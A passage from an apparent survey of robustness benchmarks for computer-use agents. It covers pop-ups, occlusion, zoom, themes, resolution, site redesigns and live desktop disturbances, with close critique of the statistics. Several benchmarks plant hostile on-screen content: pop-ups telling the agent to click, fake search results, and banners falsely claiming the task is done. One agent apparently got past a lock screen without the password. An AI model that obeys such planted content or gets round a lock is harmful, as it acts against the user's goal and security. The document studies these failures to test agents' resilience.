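These benchmarks do not deliberately vary how much of the target another window covers. Neither a high ScreenSpot-Pro score nor the collapse of a seven-billion-parameter model at L4 establishes how a current model would perform at that level. To find out, a tester would need to run the occlusion experiment on that model.

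### Earlier static tests with distracting content

Static tests can also measure whether an agent chooses the right action when something on the screen suggests another one. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Caution for the Environment*, built 1,198 items of this kind:

- 662 show a shopping site with a pop-up, which the agent should decline or close.
- 250 show search results with a fake result among the real ones.
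- 176 show product recommendations with an invented product among them.
- 110 show a chat window in which messages suggest an action unrelated to the user's goal.

Each answer counts as correct, distracted (the agent follows the irrelevant content) or invalid (the action is not available on the screen). These categories separate errors that a plain success rate would combine, such as accepting an unwanted offer and trying to click a button that does not exist.

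GPT-4o did best of the ten models, averaging 74.3% correct and 9.1% distracted across the four scenarios. Each scenario counts equally, so the 110 chat items carry as much weight as the 662 pop-ups. GPT-4o was correct on 86.6% of pop-ups, 94.0% of searches and 92.1% of recommendations, but on only 24.6% of chats, where most of its answers were invalid. Counting every item equally would raise its overall score to about 83%. Other models were much easier to distract. For example, GLM-4v followed the pop-up 59.1% of the time.

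General models such as GPT-4o could name a button instead of giving its coordinates, so their results reflect choice of action more than grounding. Ma and colleagues' main results also include no matching screens without the distracting content, so they show how often models followed a distraction but not how much performance dropped because of it.

*GUI-Robust* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses whole recorded tasks. Volunteers went about their usual activities on websites and Windows programs while software recorded the screen and their actions at every step. Only 200 of the 5,318 tasks contain an anomaly. The anomalies are of seven types: an action that has no effect, an unexpected login page, a CAPTCHA, an advertising pop-up, a cookie banner, a slow page and a lost connection. Besides clicking and typing, the agent can wait or ask for human help, and asking for help may be the right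 response to a login page.

The agent sees the recorded screens in order and predicts the next action for each. A task counts as a success only if every action and every location matches the recording. On ordinary tasks, UI-TARS-1.5-7B succeeded 21.6% of the time and CogAgent-9B 14.4%. On 197 tasks with anomalies, their success rates were 4.7% and 2.1%.

These differences are relative drops of 78% and 85%, but they are not true measures of robustness, because the ordinary and abnormal tasks are different and the abnormal ones might have been harder even without the anomalies.

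The scores for individual steps suggest that UI-TARS went wrong mainly in choosing actions rather than in locating elements. Its accuracy at choosing the action fell from 35.4% on ordinary tasks to 28.9% on abnormal ones, while its accuracy at locating elements hardly changed, from 62.3% to 61.8%. In one case, it met an unexpected login page on 58.com and tried to click the site's name again. Locating the name more accurately would not have helped, because clicking it would have led back to the same page.

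The strict scoring also marks some good responses as failures. If the person in the recording closed an advertisement with its cross and the agent presses Escape, the agent fails the task. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that allowing only one correct route is a limitation, and suggest moving to live environments, where agents can be scored on the final result.

### The same pop-up in an accessibility tree

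*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests agents that read the screen as text. It freezes web tasks at a chosen step and adds a pop-up to the accessibility tree. Some pop-ups advertise products related to the user's shopping task, and others announce a software update with a feature the user appears to need.

The elements that the pop-up would have covered on a screen stayed in the list, as is usual in such trees. The pop-up's elements went at the end, as in a real example that the researchers examined.

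Most models ignored the pop-up. Eleven of the thirteen failed between 0 and 2% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed 8% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 15%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that weaker models may have overlooked the end of the list, in which case their perfect scores would be partly due to inattention.

Text does not always protect agents from pop-ups. Ma and colleagues also gave models the screenshot with a written list of available actions, which included the pop-up's buttons. GPT-4o then followed the pop-up 26.0% of the time, up from 6.5% with the screenshot alone.

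The two tests also reward different behaviour. In Ma and colleagues' test the agent has to decline or close the pop-up, whereas in *MIRAGE-Bench* an agent earns full marks if it ignores the pop-up and carries on. Ignoring it works on some sites, because using the main page dismisses the pop-up, but on others the agent would be stuck because the page accepts no clicks until the visitor responds. These two kinds of site can't be told apart from a frozen screen.

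### From one click to a whole task

On a live desktop, an agent can move a covering window aside, or click a visible edge of the window it needs to bring that window to the front. WinDeskGround counts that click as a miss, although it may be the best move available. An agent that scores 11% at L5 could therefore do considerably better in actual use, if it notices that the target is hidden.

A static test can partly test how an agent handles a covered target by accepting two kinds of answer. The agent either gives the target's location or reports that something covers it and names the window to bring forward. Scoring the two kinds of answer separately shows whether the agent failed to see the target or saw that it was covered and had no way to respond.

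Static scores can also make an agent look better than it is, because a whole task needs many correct clicks. An agent that hits 90% of its targets has only about a 35% chance of making ten clicks in a row without a miss, if the misses are independent. How much this matters depends on how well the agent notices and corrects its mistakes, which can only be tested on an interface that responds, not on a single screenshot. *D-GARA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses running Android apps and interrupts agents with permission requests and battery warnings. Testers can also open overlapping windows during a live desktop task.

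## Varying layout, appearance and content

Many differences between screens last much longer than a pop-up. One person uses a calendar in dark mode, another uses it in German, and a third zooms out to fit more on the screen. A software update may then move the buttons for all three. A benchmark with one fixed version of each program can't measure how much these differences affect an agent.

A tester builds several versions of an interface and runs the same tasks on each. The task's data stay the same and, as with other stressors, it is best to change one property at a time. The agent should attempt each task several times per version, since two versions' scores can differ by chance. The success check should read the program's stored data, because a check that looks for a label on the page may fail if a version translates the label into German.

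Altering saved web pages is the easiest way to create versions of an interface, but it limits tests to single steps. Purpose-built apps with adjustable settings can test whole tasks, though they are simpler than commercial software. Old and new releases of real software are the most realistic, but they differ in many ways at once, so it is harder to identify why an agent fails.

### Zoom, restyling and smaller text

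Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Perturbed*, worked with saved pages. They took 390 steps from Mind2Web, a collection of recorded tasks on real websites, and rendered each page in four ways:

- unchanged;
- restyled, with a new visual theme and the buttons in a different order;
- at 70% zoom;
- with text at about 80% of its normal size.

They kept a step only if the target's box was correct and the page still looked plausible in all four renderings. Each step also has a direct instruction that names the target ("Click on 'Submit' button") and a relational instruction that describes where the target is ("Click on the button above 'Email'"). The combinations give 3,120 test items.

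The three tested models have seven billion parameters each. Qwen2.5-VL is a general model, UI-TARS-1.5 is Qwen2.5-VL with added GUI training, and GTA1 is UI-TARS-1.5 trained further with rewards for correct clicks. The table averages runs with and without written reasoning.

| Model | Direct, unchanged page | Relational, unchanged page | Cost of relational wording | Cost of zoom, direct | Cost of zoom, relational |
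|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA1-7B | 92.8% | 65.8% | 27 points | 3.6 points | 7.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.9% | 45.0% | 42 points | 3.3 points | 4.9 points |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 91.0% | 35.0% | 56 points | 6.2 points | 5.4 points |

Zooming out lowered accuracy by 3 to 8 points, and the loss was statistically significant in nine of twelve comparisons. Restyling changed almost as many individual answers as zooming out did, but average accuracy changed by less than 3 points, and only one of the twelve comparisons was significant. Smaller text made no significant difference in any comparison. Wu and colleagues also shrink text, and rotate phone screens from portrait to landscape, but in live tasks.

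Relational wording changes the instruction but not the page, so the much larger loss it causes reflects a model's ability to find a target without a name to match, not its robustness to the interface. This ability matters when icons have no labels or a page has a column of identical "Edit" buttons. In one failure, a model worked out that the link to the left of "Side effects" was "Interactions", but then clicked a link on the right.

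UI-TARS did better than Qwen2.5-VL on direct instructions but 10 points worse on relational ones, despite its additional GUI training. Written reasoning narrowed UI-TARS's gap between direct and relational instructions from 63 points to 49, but made GTA1 less accurate in every condition. Wang and colleagues report no human scores for the relational instructions, so some of the errors may come from unclear wording.

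All three models date from 2025, and the experiment included no leading commercial agent. The sizes of these losses are therefore weak evidence of how much current agents would lose.

### Do the models remember positions?

Wang and colleagues suggest that the zoom result occurs because models learn where elements usually appear at a fixed scale. They saw models click where the target had been on the full-size page. Suppose the centre of a Submit button is at (1000, 600), and the page shrinks towards its top left corner. At 70% zoom the centre is at (700, 420), so a click near (1000, 600) would suggest that the model had learned the old position from this page or similar ones.

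However, zooming out also makes the target smaller. A button of 100 by 40 pixels becomes 70 by 28, about half its original area. A click 16 pixels below the centre would hit the original button but miss the smaller one. Accuracy could therefore fall even if the model had learned nothing about positions.

The restyling result is some evidence against the explanation. Restyling changes the order of the buttons, so a model that relied on remembered positions should have lost accuracy there too. Its accuracy may not have dropped, though, if most buttons moved only a short distance.

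Two further tests would help to decide whether accuracy falls on zoomed-out screenshots because agents rely on remembered positions or because the targets are smaller. The first moves the page's contents without resizing them, for example by adding a blank margin. Steady accuracy would count against remembered positions. The second enlarges the zoomed-out screenshot until the button has its original size in pixels. If accuracy then recovered fully, the loss would come from small targets. Sorting the misses by location would also help, since small targets should produce clicks just outside the button, while remembered positions should produce clicks near its old location. Wang and colleagues describe clicks near the old location but do not count them.

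Both causes may contribute. The blind zones in *ScreenHaystack* show that position alone can affect UI-TARS-1.5-7B, even when the target's size stays the same.

### Six apps in eight versions

*OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025) provides six small working apps: a calendar, a messenger, a map, a to-do list, a shop and a code editor. Each app reads its colours, fonts and contents from a settings file, so a tester can make a new version by editing the file. The success check compares the app's complete state with the required one, so an agent that adds "buy milk" to the to-do list but deletes another entry fails.

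The main experiment tested seven agents on fifteen short tasks, in more than 10,000 runs. Each task had eight versions: the default, three with a changed appearance and four with changed content. The "adversarial" version contains text meant to derail the agent, such as a banner stating that the task is already complete. The table gives average success rates over all the tasks for five of the agents.

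| Version | Claude 4 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Kimi-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | UI-TARS-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 75% | 78% | 21% | 8% | 41% |
| Black and white | 77% | 82% | 29% | 5% | 42% |
| Dark theme | 69% | 81% | 12% | 5% | 5% |
| Hard-to-read font | 76% | 84% | 23% | 3% | 43% |
| German text | 82% | 79% | 2% | 2% | 42% |
| Long descriptions | 78% | 82% | 12% | 14% | 19% |
| Misleading descriptions | 75% | 79% | 7% | 23% | 23% |
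| Adversarial descriptions | 75% | 81% | 2% | 10% | 23% |

Ullrich and colleagues report that the success rate of Kimi-VL, a small open model, ranged from 63% to 4% depending on the version, counting only tasks that the model solved in at least one version. Over all fifteen tasks, its success rate ranged from 29% to 2%.

The same change can help one agent and harm another, so averaging the agents together would hide most of these effects. German text raised Claude's score by 7 points, lowered Kimi-VL's by 19 and hardly affected UI-TARS's. Misleading descriptions halved UI-TARS's score but nearly tripled Qwen2.5-VL's. The default version is not always the easiest, since GPT-4o did slightly worse on it than on any other.

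The scores of Claude and GPT-4o may have been steadier partly because these models received the accessibility tree as well as the screenshot, and a dark theme or an unusual font does not change the tree. UI-TARS received only the screenshot. In a smaller experiment with to-do tasks, GPT-4o succeeded every time with the tree and never without it. However, Kimi-VL's score varied widely even though it also received the tree.

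The misleading and adversarial versions put false information on the screen, so their results belong with those for hostile content, not in an average over themes, fonts and languages. Long descriptions contain nothing false, but they can still cause an agent to make mistakes. Qwen2.5-VL opened an app irrelevant to the task in 40% of runs with long descriptions, compared with 3% in the default version.

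Content also varies between users. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026) tests this on phones by comparing the same task across apps filled with different users' records. These differences are permanent, so an agent can't wait for them to pass as it might with a notification.

### Two large effects in detail

Ullrich and colleagues write that Claude 4 Sonnet's success rate at sending a message ranged from 20% to 75%. Their detailed results show that this task was to forward one contact's latest message to another. Claude succeeded in 20% of runs with the dark theme, 75% in German and 100% with long descriptions, so the full range is wider than the one in the text. When the task was simply to send a given message, Claude succeeded every time in the default version.

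The forwarding figures may rest on very few runs. A rate of 75% could be three successes in four runs, and 20% could be one in five. With those counts, a gap this large in the same direction would arise by chance about one time in six. The two rates are also the highest and lowest of eight scores, which makes a large gap more likely.

The fall in UI-TARS's score in the dark theme, from 41% to 5%, is an average over all the tasks and therefore firmer. The agent also opened an irrelevant app in 50% of runs, compared with 5% in the default version. Ullrich and colleagues suggest that the dark theme's lower contrast may be responsible. Their own test of screen resolution makes this doubtful:

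| Resolution | Default | Dark theme |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 × 1080 | 69% | 6% |
| 1280 × 720 | 63% | 61% |
| 480 × 320 | 48% | 47% |

The dark theme hurt the agent only at the highest resolution. Its colours are the same at all three resolutions, so low contrast alone can't explain the drop. A tester who ran only the 1280 × 720 version would conclude that UI-TARS handles dark mode well. When one change has a surprisingly large effect, it is worth repeating the test at another resolution before attributing the effect to the change itself. The default scores here are higher than the 41% in the main results, so the two experiments are not directly comparable.

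These agents are dated too. GPT-4o came out in 2024 and Claude 4 Sonnet in 2025, and far stronger models have since replaced both.

### Variation within and across versions

An agent may give much the same results each time it runs in one version and quite different results in another. To measure this, Ullrich and colleagues compare the variation within one version with the variation over all versions. They count a success as 1 and a failure as 0. For *n* runs with results *r*₁ to *r*ₙ and an average result of *r̄*, the mean absolute deviation is

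(|*r*₁ − *r̄*| + … + |*r*ₙ − *r̄*|) / *n*

They calculate this for the runs in a single version and again for the runs in all versions pooled, then divide the first figure by the second. A ratio near 1 means that testing more versions reveals little extra variation, while a ratio near 0 means that testing a single version misses almost all of the variation.

In this invented example, an agent attempts one task four times in each of three versions:

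| Version | Results | Success rate | Mean absolute deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 100% | 0 |
| Dark | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0% | 0 |
| German | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 50% | 0.5 |
| All twelve runs | 6 successes, 6 failures | 50% | 0.5 |

A tester who used only the light version would find no variation, so the ratio would be 0 divided by 0.5, which is 0. If the tester instead averages the deviations of the three versions, the result is about 0.17 and the ratio is one third.

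Ullrich and colleagues also found that, for Qwen2.5-VL, Kimi-VL and UI-TARS, the standard deviation across versions was more than twice that within a fixed version. Testing a single version would have made all three agents look more consistent than they were.

The mean absolute deviation has to appear alongside the success rate. When each result is 1 or 0, the deviation equals 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the success rate, so it is zero whether an agent always fails or always succeeds. GPT-4o without the accessibility tree failed the to-do tasks in every font, colour scheme and language, so it scored as perfectly consistent.

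Chance can also make the pooled deviation larger than the average deviation within versions. If each version has the same number of runs, the pooled deviation can never be smaller than that average. If an agent is equally likely to succeed in all eight versions and runs three times in each, the expected pooled deviation is still about 1.4 times the expected deviation within a version, because three runs often happen to give the same result. To allow for this, a tester can shuffle the version labels among the runs many times and recalculate the ratio of within-version to pooled deviation each time. The versions matter only if the real ratio is lower than nearly all the shuffled ones.

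### Screen resolution

*UI-CUBE* (Cristescu, Talmacel and colleagues, 2025) tested resolution more thoroughly, running every task at three resolutions. The benchmark has 136 simple tasks, such as choosing a date in a calendar, and 90 complex ones, such as compiling data from several tables or filing an expense report in a mock business program. The researchers work for UiPath, which sells automation software, and three of the five agents they tested are versions of UiPath's own agent.

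| Agent | Simple, 1024 × 768 | Simple, 1080p | Simple, 4K | Complex, 1024 × 768 | Complex, 1080p | Complex, 4K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Computer Use 4.0 | 89.0% | 73.5% | 37.5% | 11.9% | 11.9% | 4.5% |
| OpenAI computer-use-preview | 91.2% | 84.6% | 35.3% | 11.9% | 16.4% | 3.0% |
| UiPath with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.6% | 82.4% | 39.0% | 10.5% | 13.4% | 11.9% |
| UiPath with GPT-5 mini | 90.4% | 89.0% | 51.5% | 13.4% | 26.9% | 14.9% |
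| UiPath with GPT-5 | 94.1% | 91.2% | 69.1% | 17.9% | 28.4% | 11.9% |

On simple tasks, every agent did worse as the resolution rose, scoring 25 to 56 points lower at 4K than at the lowest resolution. People completed 97.9% of these tasks. Cristescu and colleagues attribute the losses to grounding errors, since a larger screen offers more places to click. Software can add to the problem by shrinking the screenshot before the model sees it. If a 4K image is reduced to 1080p, a button 30 pixels high becomes 15 pixels high. Many people with 4K monitors also set the system to enlarge everything on the screen, so a tester should record this scaling along with the resolution.

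UiPath's three agents use the same components to locate elements and differ only in the model that plans the work, but their scores on simple tasks at 4K range from 39.0% to 69.1%. A better planner therefore seems to make up for some grounding errors, perhaps by detecting missed clicks and trying again.

Four of the five agents did best on complex tasks at 1080p, and the fifth, Claude, did equally well at the two lower resolutions. A larger screen shows more of a table at once and reduces scrolling, which may outweigh the disadvantage of smaller targets up to a point. The evidence for this is limited. The percentages for complex tasks fit a set of 67 tasks better than the stated 90, and if there were 67, the agent with GPT-5 would have completed 12 at the lowest resolution, 19 at 1080p and 8 at 4K.

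All five agents date from 2025. Leading models have since become much better at pointing on high-resolution screens, so current agents would probably lose less performance at 4K.

### Old and new versions of a website

A redesign can change the steps of a task as well as the look of the page. *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) recreates an encyclopaedia, a news site and a shop in six versions each, most of them in the style of a different period of web design. The search box may be at the bottom of the page in an early version, while a modern version may have pop-up advertisements and only an icon for the search button. The 231 goals and the underlying data stay the same across the six versions, giving 1,386 tasks.

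Ishmam and Marino found that image-based agents were more vulnerable to these changes, while text-based agents became brittle after training on a single version. Old pages are often awkward to navigate by sight but simple in their code, so the same version can be hard for an agent that reads screenshots and easy for one that reads the accessibility tree.

Some agents save procedures from past tasks and reuse them, such as the steps for filtering a shop's orders by status. Researchers call these procedures skills. While benchmarks such as StressWeb test an agent's general robustness, Chen, Zhou and Li (2026), in *SkillShift-Bench*, tested whether skills still work after a website changes. They used 355 tasks on three systems:

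- GitLab, a platform for software developers, in versions 12.0.0 and 16.0.6.
- Magento, a program for running online shops, in versions 1.9.3 and 2.4.6.
- WordPress, a program for publishing websites, with two different visual themes.

The agents learned their skills on the first version of each system and then attempted tasks on both. Each version also appeared in two variants, one with altered styling and page code and one with a dialog that blocked the page until the agent dismissed it. Chen and colleagues checked by hand that every task had a solution in all six conditions, but they did not measure how well people do on the tasks. The table compares four methods of learning skills.

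| Method | Old version | Old, altered code | Old, blocking dialog | New version | New, altered code | New, blocking dialog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWM | 50.1% | 43.4% | 22.5% | 41.3% | 37.7% | 16.9% |
| ASI | 53.7% | 48.8% | 24.4% | 41.8% | 33.2% | 15.8% |
| SkillWeaver | 35.1% | 28.8% | 15.6% | 17.8% | 13.9% | 9.7% |
| WALT | 46.8% | 43.5% | 25.5% | 41.2% | 32.7% | 19.1% |

Moving to the new version lowered scores by 6 to 17 points. The blocking dialog lowered them more, by 20 to 29 points on the old version, even though the agent had to dismiss it only once per task.

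Outdated skills can explain only part of the loss, because some agents hardly used their skills. On the new version, ASI called a skill about once in ten tasks, and 13.5% of those calls failed, or roughly one failed call in every 70 tasks. That is far too few to account for a 12-point drop. The new interface may have been harder for the agent. Running the same agent without skills on both versions would show how much harder, but the main comparison doesn't include such an agent. SkillWeaver called skills more than once per task and lost the most, but very few of its calls failed outright.

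These agents used DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. All three models date from 2025, and the last two were small even then, so leading agents may cope better with both the redesigns and the dialog.

Chen and colleagues also examined Magento tasks that ASI, running on GPT-5 mini, had solved before a change and failed afterwards. A change to the page's code turned a status filter, which the skill handled as a drop-down list, into a table header. The agent kept trying to select from it until it ran out of steps. On the old version, the agent had taken five steps to find the total payment for the last five completed orders. On the new one, it immediately gave an outdated figure without opening the orders page.

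The agent ran out of steps in nine of the ten failures after a code change, compared with six of the thirteen failures on the new version. A step limit exposes an agent stuck in a loop, but not one that quickly reports a wrong answer.

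## Disturbing live desktop tasks

In a live test, the agent works on a running computer while the tester's software disturbs it. The agent can close a window, wait or undo a wrong click, and its score depends on whether it finishes the task. Two benchmarks from 2026, AgentHijack (published at the machine learning conference ICML) and OSWorld-Noisy (released in June), run OSWorld tasks this way. Pop-ups in AgentHijack lowered the score of the open model UI-TARS-1.5-7B by 14 percentage points, while the interruptions in OSWorld-Noisy lowered it by only 2.

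### How a disturbance enters the machine

Test software on a host computer controls the virtual machine. If the task is to save a document, this software can introduce a disturbance at three points:

- Before the first turn, the software can change the machine, for example by locking the screen or opening a second program.
- After it captures the screen, it can edit the image, for example by drawing a subtitle across it.
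- Between turns, it can act on the machine as a second user would, for example by minimising the word processor.

Edited images are easy to reproduce exactly and can't damage the document, but the agent can't remove anything added to them. Changes to the machine are more realistic but harder to control, because a program may open a little later in one run than in another.

AgentHijack uses all three points. Sun and colleagues sort its nine disturbances, which they call corruptions, into three groups:

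| Group | Corruption | Default form |
|---|---|---|
| Visual disruptors | Pop-up | A box of 960 × 540 pixels with an instruction to click, drawn on the screenshot |
| | Resolution change | The screenshot shrunk to half its width and height |
| | Marks | 50 red stars drawn on the screenshot |
| | Subtitle | A line of text drawn near the bottom of the screenshot |
| | Multiple apps | An unrelated program, usually the code editor VS Code, opened at the start |
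| Unexpected operations | Accidental touch | A click on a random button at step 3 |
| | App minimisation | A keyboard shortcut that minimises every window at step 3 |
| Environment errors | Network error | Firewall rules that block outside connections before the agent starts |
| | Verification | A keyboard shortcut that locks the screen before the agent starts |

Each corruption applies to all 369 OSWorld tasks, which gives 3,321 combinations. A tester can edit a configuration file to change settings such as the pop-up's text or the step at which a stray click happens.

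### One agent under nine disturbances

UI-TARS-1.5-7B had the highest clean score of the nine models that Sun and colleagues compared. It worked from screenshots alone.

| Condition | Success rate | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 24.2% | – | – |
| Pop-up | 10.3% | 13.9 points | 58% |
| Verification | 10.5% | 13.7 points | 57% |
| Resolution change | 11.7% | 12.5 points | 52% |
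| Multiple apps | 19.3% | 5.0 points | 20% |
| App minimisation | 20.8% | 3.4 points | 14% |
| Network error | 22.0% | 2.2 points | 9% |
| Accidental touch | 22.5% | 1.7 points | 7% |
| Subtitle | 22.8% | 1.5 points | 6% |
| Marks | 23.3% | 0.9 points | 4% |

Pop-ups, the login check and the resolution change reduced performance far more than the other six disturbances. All three have features that make it hard to attribute the losses to ordinary clutter.

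The pop-up fills a quarter of the screen and tells the agent to click at given coordinates to install an extension. It isn't clear how often the pop-up covers the target. Sun and colleagues describe the "overlap" setting, which is on by default, as letting the pop-up cover buttons, but in their published algorithm it makes the software look for an empty area. The performance loss comes mostly from distraction if the pop-ups appeared in empty areas, but some of it comes from occlusion if they covered buttons. Saving the edited screenshots and counting the covered targets would show how often this happened.

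UI-TARS was not given the password and should have been stuck at the locked screen, yet it scored 10.5%, equivalent to about 39 tasks. It may have guessed the password, which was "password". It may also have passed some of OSWorld's deliberately impossible tasks, which an agent passes by declaring them impossible. Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose instructions included the password, fell only from 8.1% to 7.8%.

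The resolution change shrinks the image but not the screen. If the centre of the Save button is at (1240, 56), it appears at (620, 28) in the half-size image. If the agent answers with the smaller coordinates, the click lands far from the button unless the software doubles them. The published algorithm doesn't show this conversion, although the software may perform it elsewhere. Testers who reuse the method without checking the conversion may measure an error in their own software. A real resolution change would also make programs rearrange their toolbars, which shrinking the image doesn't reproduce.

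The smallest drops may be due to chance. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* that an agent may fail a task it has completed before, even if nothing has changed. Suppose 37 of the 369 tasks, or 10%, came out differently in two clean runs. The difference between the two success rates would then have a standard error of about 1.6 points, so drops of up to about 3 points could easily occur without any disturbance. The results for marks, subtitles, stray clicks and the lost connection fall within this range, but the one for pop-ups does not.

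The network result is also limited because many OSWorld tasks use only local files and the firewall rules let existing connections continue. The drop on tasks that need the internet could therefore be much larger than the 2.2 points measured over all 369 tasks.

The effect of each disturbance varied among the UI-TARS models. With pop-ups, UI-TARS-72B-DPO's score fell from 22.4% to 15.5%, and UI-TARS-7B-DPO's from 16.2% to 13.1%. Both still did better with pop-ups than UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which had beaten them in the clean condition. The stray click lowered the 72B model's score by 7.9 points and UI-TARS-1.5-7B's by 1.7. This comparison is less reliable than the one for pop-ups because the software picks the button at random, so the two models may have faced different clicks on the same task.

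### Three recurring failures

Sun and colleagues also examined individual runs of UI-TARS-1.5-7B and found three kinds of failure. They present typical cases but do not count how often each kind occurs.

The agent clicked on a pop-up even though the button it needed was fully visible. Its clicks missed their targets when there were marks or subtitles, or when the screenshot was shrunk. When an extra program was open, it sometimes worked in the wrong window.

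In one run, the stray click opened a menu while the agent was creating a Python file. The agent turned to the menu and tried to save the file, which did not exist yet. In another run, the software minimised the windows, and the agent wrongly concluded that its own previous action had closed the program.

The agent makes this mistake because its history contains its own actions and the screenshots that followed them, but not anyone else's actions. If the last entry is a click on "File" and the window then disappears, the click looks like the cause. This problem would come up constantly on a shared computer, and Zhou and colleagues warn in *OpenGCUA* that an agent must not attribute every change to its own actions.

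The agent assumed that the starting state was sound. It kept trying to load pages when there was no connection, and kept acting as if it could get past the lock screen.

Instructions can encourage this last failure. The prompt for general-purpose models such as GPT-4o says the agent has a "good internet connection", which is false in the network test. It also tells the agent not to give up easily on a task that seems impossible. An agent that keeps reloading a dead page is partly following these instructions. Testers should remove such lines or describe the machine accurately, unless they want to test whether the agent notices that its instructions are wrong.

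### How OSWorld-Noisy interrupts a task

OSWorld-Noisy draws its interruptions from the 153 scripts that Zhou and colleagues wrote for *ENVS*. Each script, which they call a noise generator, produces a command for the virtual machine. The script makes some choices at random, so it can cause many different events.

The team trained agents on 129 generators and held out the other 24 for testing, because a trained agent might otherwise do well just by learning where the button is in a particular dialog. The base model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, received none of this training, so the split affects its score only by basing it on 24 generators instead of 153.

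In the test, each task gets one event from the held-out set, at a fixed step shared by all models. The difficulty can still differ between agents, because at step 8 one may be typing into a cell while another has already finished and is never interrupted. Testers should record whether each event took place before the agent stopped. If they excluded the uninterrupted runs from the stressed condition but kept the matching runs in the normal condition, they would remove many quick successes from the stressed results and overstate the drop in performance.

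Zhou and colleagues started with 368 of OSWorld's tasks and kept 300 for the test. They removed 13 whose success checks were unreliable after a quick reset of the machine, and 55 that needed websites the machine could not reach without a special connection. Most of the removed tasks came from two groups, with 30 of the 46 browser tasks and 29 of the 101 tasks with several applications removed.

Each model attempted every task eight times, with up to 15 steps per attempt. The score is pass@8, so one success in eight attempts is enough. For the base model, the percentages correspond to these numbers of solved tasks:

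| Task group | Clean | With one interruption |
|---|---|---|
| 86 tasks the model sometimes solves | 63 (73.3%) | 57 (66.3%) |
| 214 other tasks | 5 (2.3%) | 4 (1.9%) |
| All 300 | 68 (22.7%) | 61 (20.3%) |

The drop of 2.3 points is therefore a net loss of seven tasks. Nearly all of the loss comes from the first group, because the model solved almost none of the tasks in the second group to begin with.

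A net loss of seven tasks is small enough that it could be due to chance. If the model lost 15 tasks under the interruptions but gained eight that it had failed in the clean condition, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in five. If it lost seven and gained none, chance would be a much less likely explanation. The totals do not show which case applies, so a test report should state how many tasks changed in each direction.

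### Why the losses differ

The pop-ups in AgentHijack removed 58% of UI-TARS-1.5-7B's clean score, compared with 10% for the interruptions in OSWorld-Noisy. AgentHijack's clean score of 24.2% is a success rate, while OSWorld-Noisy's 22.7% is pass@8, the share of tasks solved at least once in eight attempts. Pass@8 can never be lower than the success rate on the same runs, so the two tests must differ even without a disturbance. They use different task sets, for instance, and different temperatures (0.6 in AgentHijack and 1.0 in OSWorld-Noisy), a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary.

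AgentHijack provides the best evidence that the stressor matters most. One model's drops range from 0.9 to 13.9 points, even though the tasks and procedure are the same throughout. The stray click and the minimised windows, which happen once and leave the agent free to recover, cause drops of 1.7 and 3.4 points. These two corruptions are closer to the single interruptions in OSWorld-Noisy, and the drops they cause are also closer to the ones reported there.

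OSWorld-Noisy is also milder because it mixes many kinds of events. An agent can ignore some notifications, and when a simulated colleague browses folders, the agent may need only one click to return to its own window.

The pop-up in AgentHijack has no setting for when it appears, and the published algorithm draws it on every screenshot it receives, so the pop-up seems to return on every turn, whatever the agent clicks. An agent with a 10% chance of clicking it on each turn would do so at least once in 65% of ten-step runs. However, the subtitle and the stars have no such setting either, and they did little harm, so persistence alone can't explain the loss. The pop-up's size, its instruction to click, or a combination of these with persistence must account for much of it.

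Sun and colleagues also tried other wording, but all three of their pop-up texts include an instruction to click. Testing a neutral message of the same size would show how much of the loss comes from that instruction.

Pass@8, the chance that an agent solves a task at least once in eight attempts, can understate a large loss in reliability. If an agent's chance of success on each attempt falls from 50% to 25%, its pass@8 falls only from 99.6% to 90.0%.

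How much the measure hid depends on how the model's successes were spread across the 86 tasks. The table applies AgentHijack's 58% relative drop to two hypothetical cases that match the clean pass@8.

| Chance of success per attempt, clean | Clean pass@8 | Pass@8 after a 58% relative drop |
|---|---|---|
| 15% on every task | 73% | 41% |
| 50% on 63 tasks, zero on the other 23 | 73% | 62% |
| Actual result in OSWorld-Noisy | 73% | 66% |

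The eight attempts could explain only a small part of the difference between the benchmarks in the first case, but most of it in the second. The average success rate over the eight attempts would show which case is closer to the truth, and calculating it requires no new runs.

**The task set.** AgentHijack includes the browser tasks that OSWorld-Noisy leaves out. Agents might be especially likely to accept an invitation to install an extension while working in a browser, but the published results are not split by application. Both tests include many tasks that the model can't solve, which limits the absolute drop in each, so these tasks are unlikely to explain the difference. The relative drops also differ widely, and OSWorld-Noisy's is about 10% even on the 86 tasks alone.

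OSWorld-Noisy allows 15 steps and leaves agents time to recover. Sun and colleagues give AgentHijack's limit as 15 in two places and as 10 in another. With a limit of 10, an agent that wastes every second step on a pop-up has only five steps for the task. A tight limit would make a recurring pop-up much more harmful but would matter less for a single interruption.

The type of stressor is therefore the most likely main cause, and the eight attempts may have hidden a substantial part of the loss in OSWorld-Noisy. The evidence on the task set and the step limit is too limited to estimate the size of their effects.

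### An experiment to decide between the explanations

A deciding experiment would hold fixed the model, its instructions and temperature, the tasks, the starting snapshots, the step limit and the number of attempts. Only the pop-up would change. It should be a real window of constant size and position, so that it can receive clicks and close. The tester would run five conditions:

- no pop-up;
- a neutral message that appears once;
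- a neutral message that returns after every action;
- an instruction to click that appears once;
- an instruction to click that returns after every action.

With eight attempts at each of the 86 tasks that the model sometimes solves, the experiment takes 3,440 runs. The same runs give both the success rate and pass@8. If the success rate falls sharply but pass@8 does not, the choice of measure explains part of the disagreement. Persistence is responsible if the loss is large only when the window returns after every action, and the wording is responsible if the loss is large only when the text tells the agent to click.

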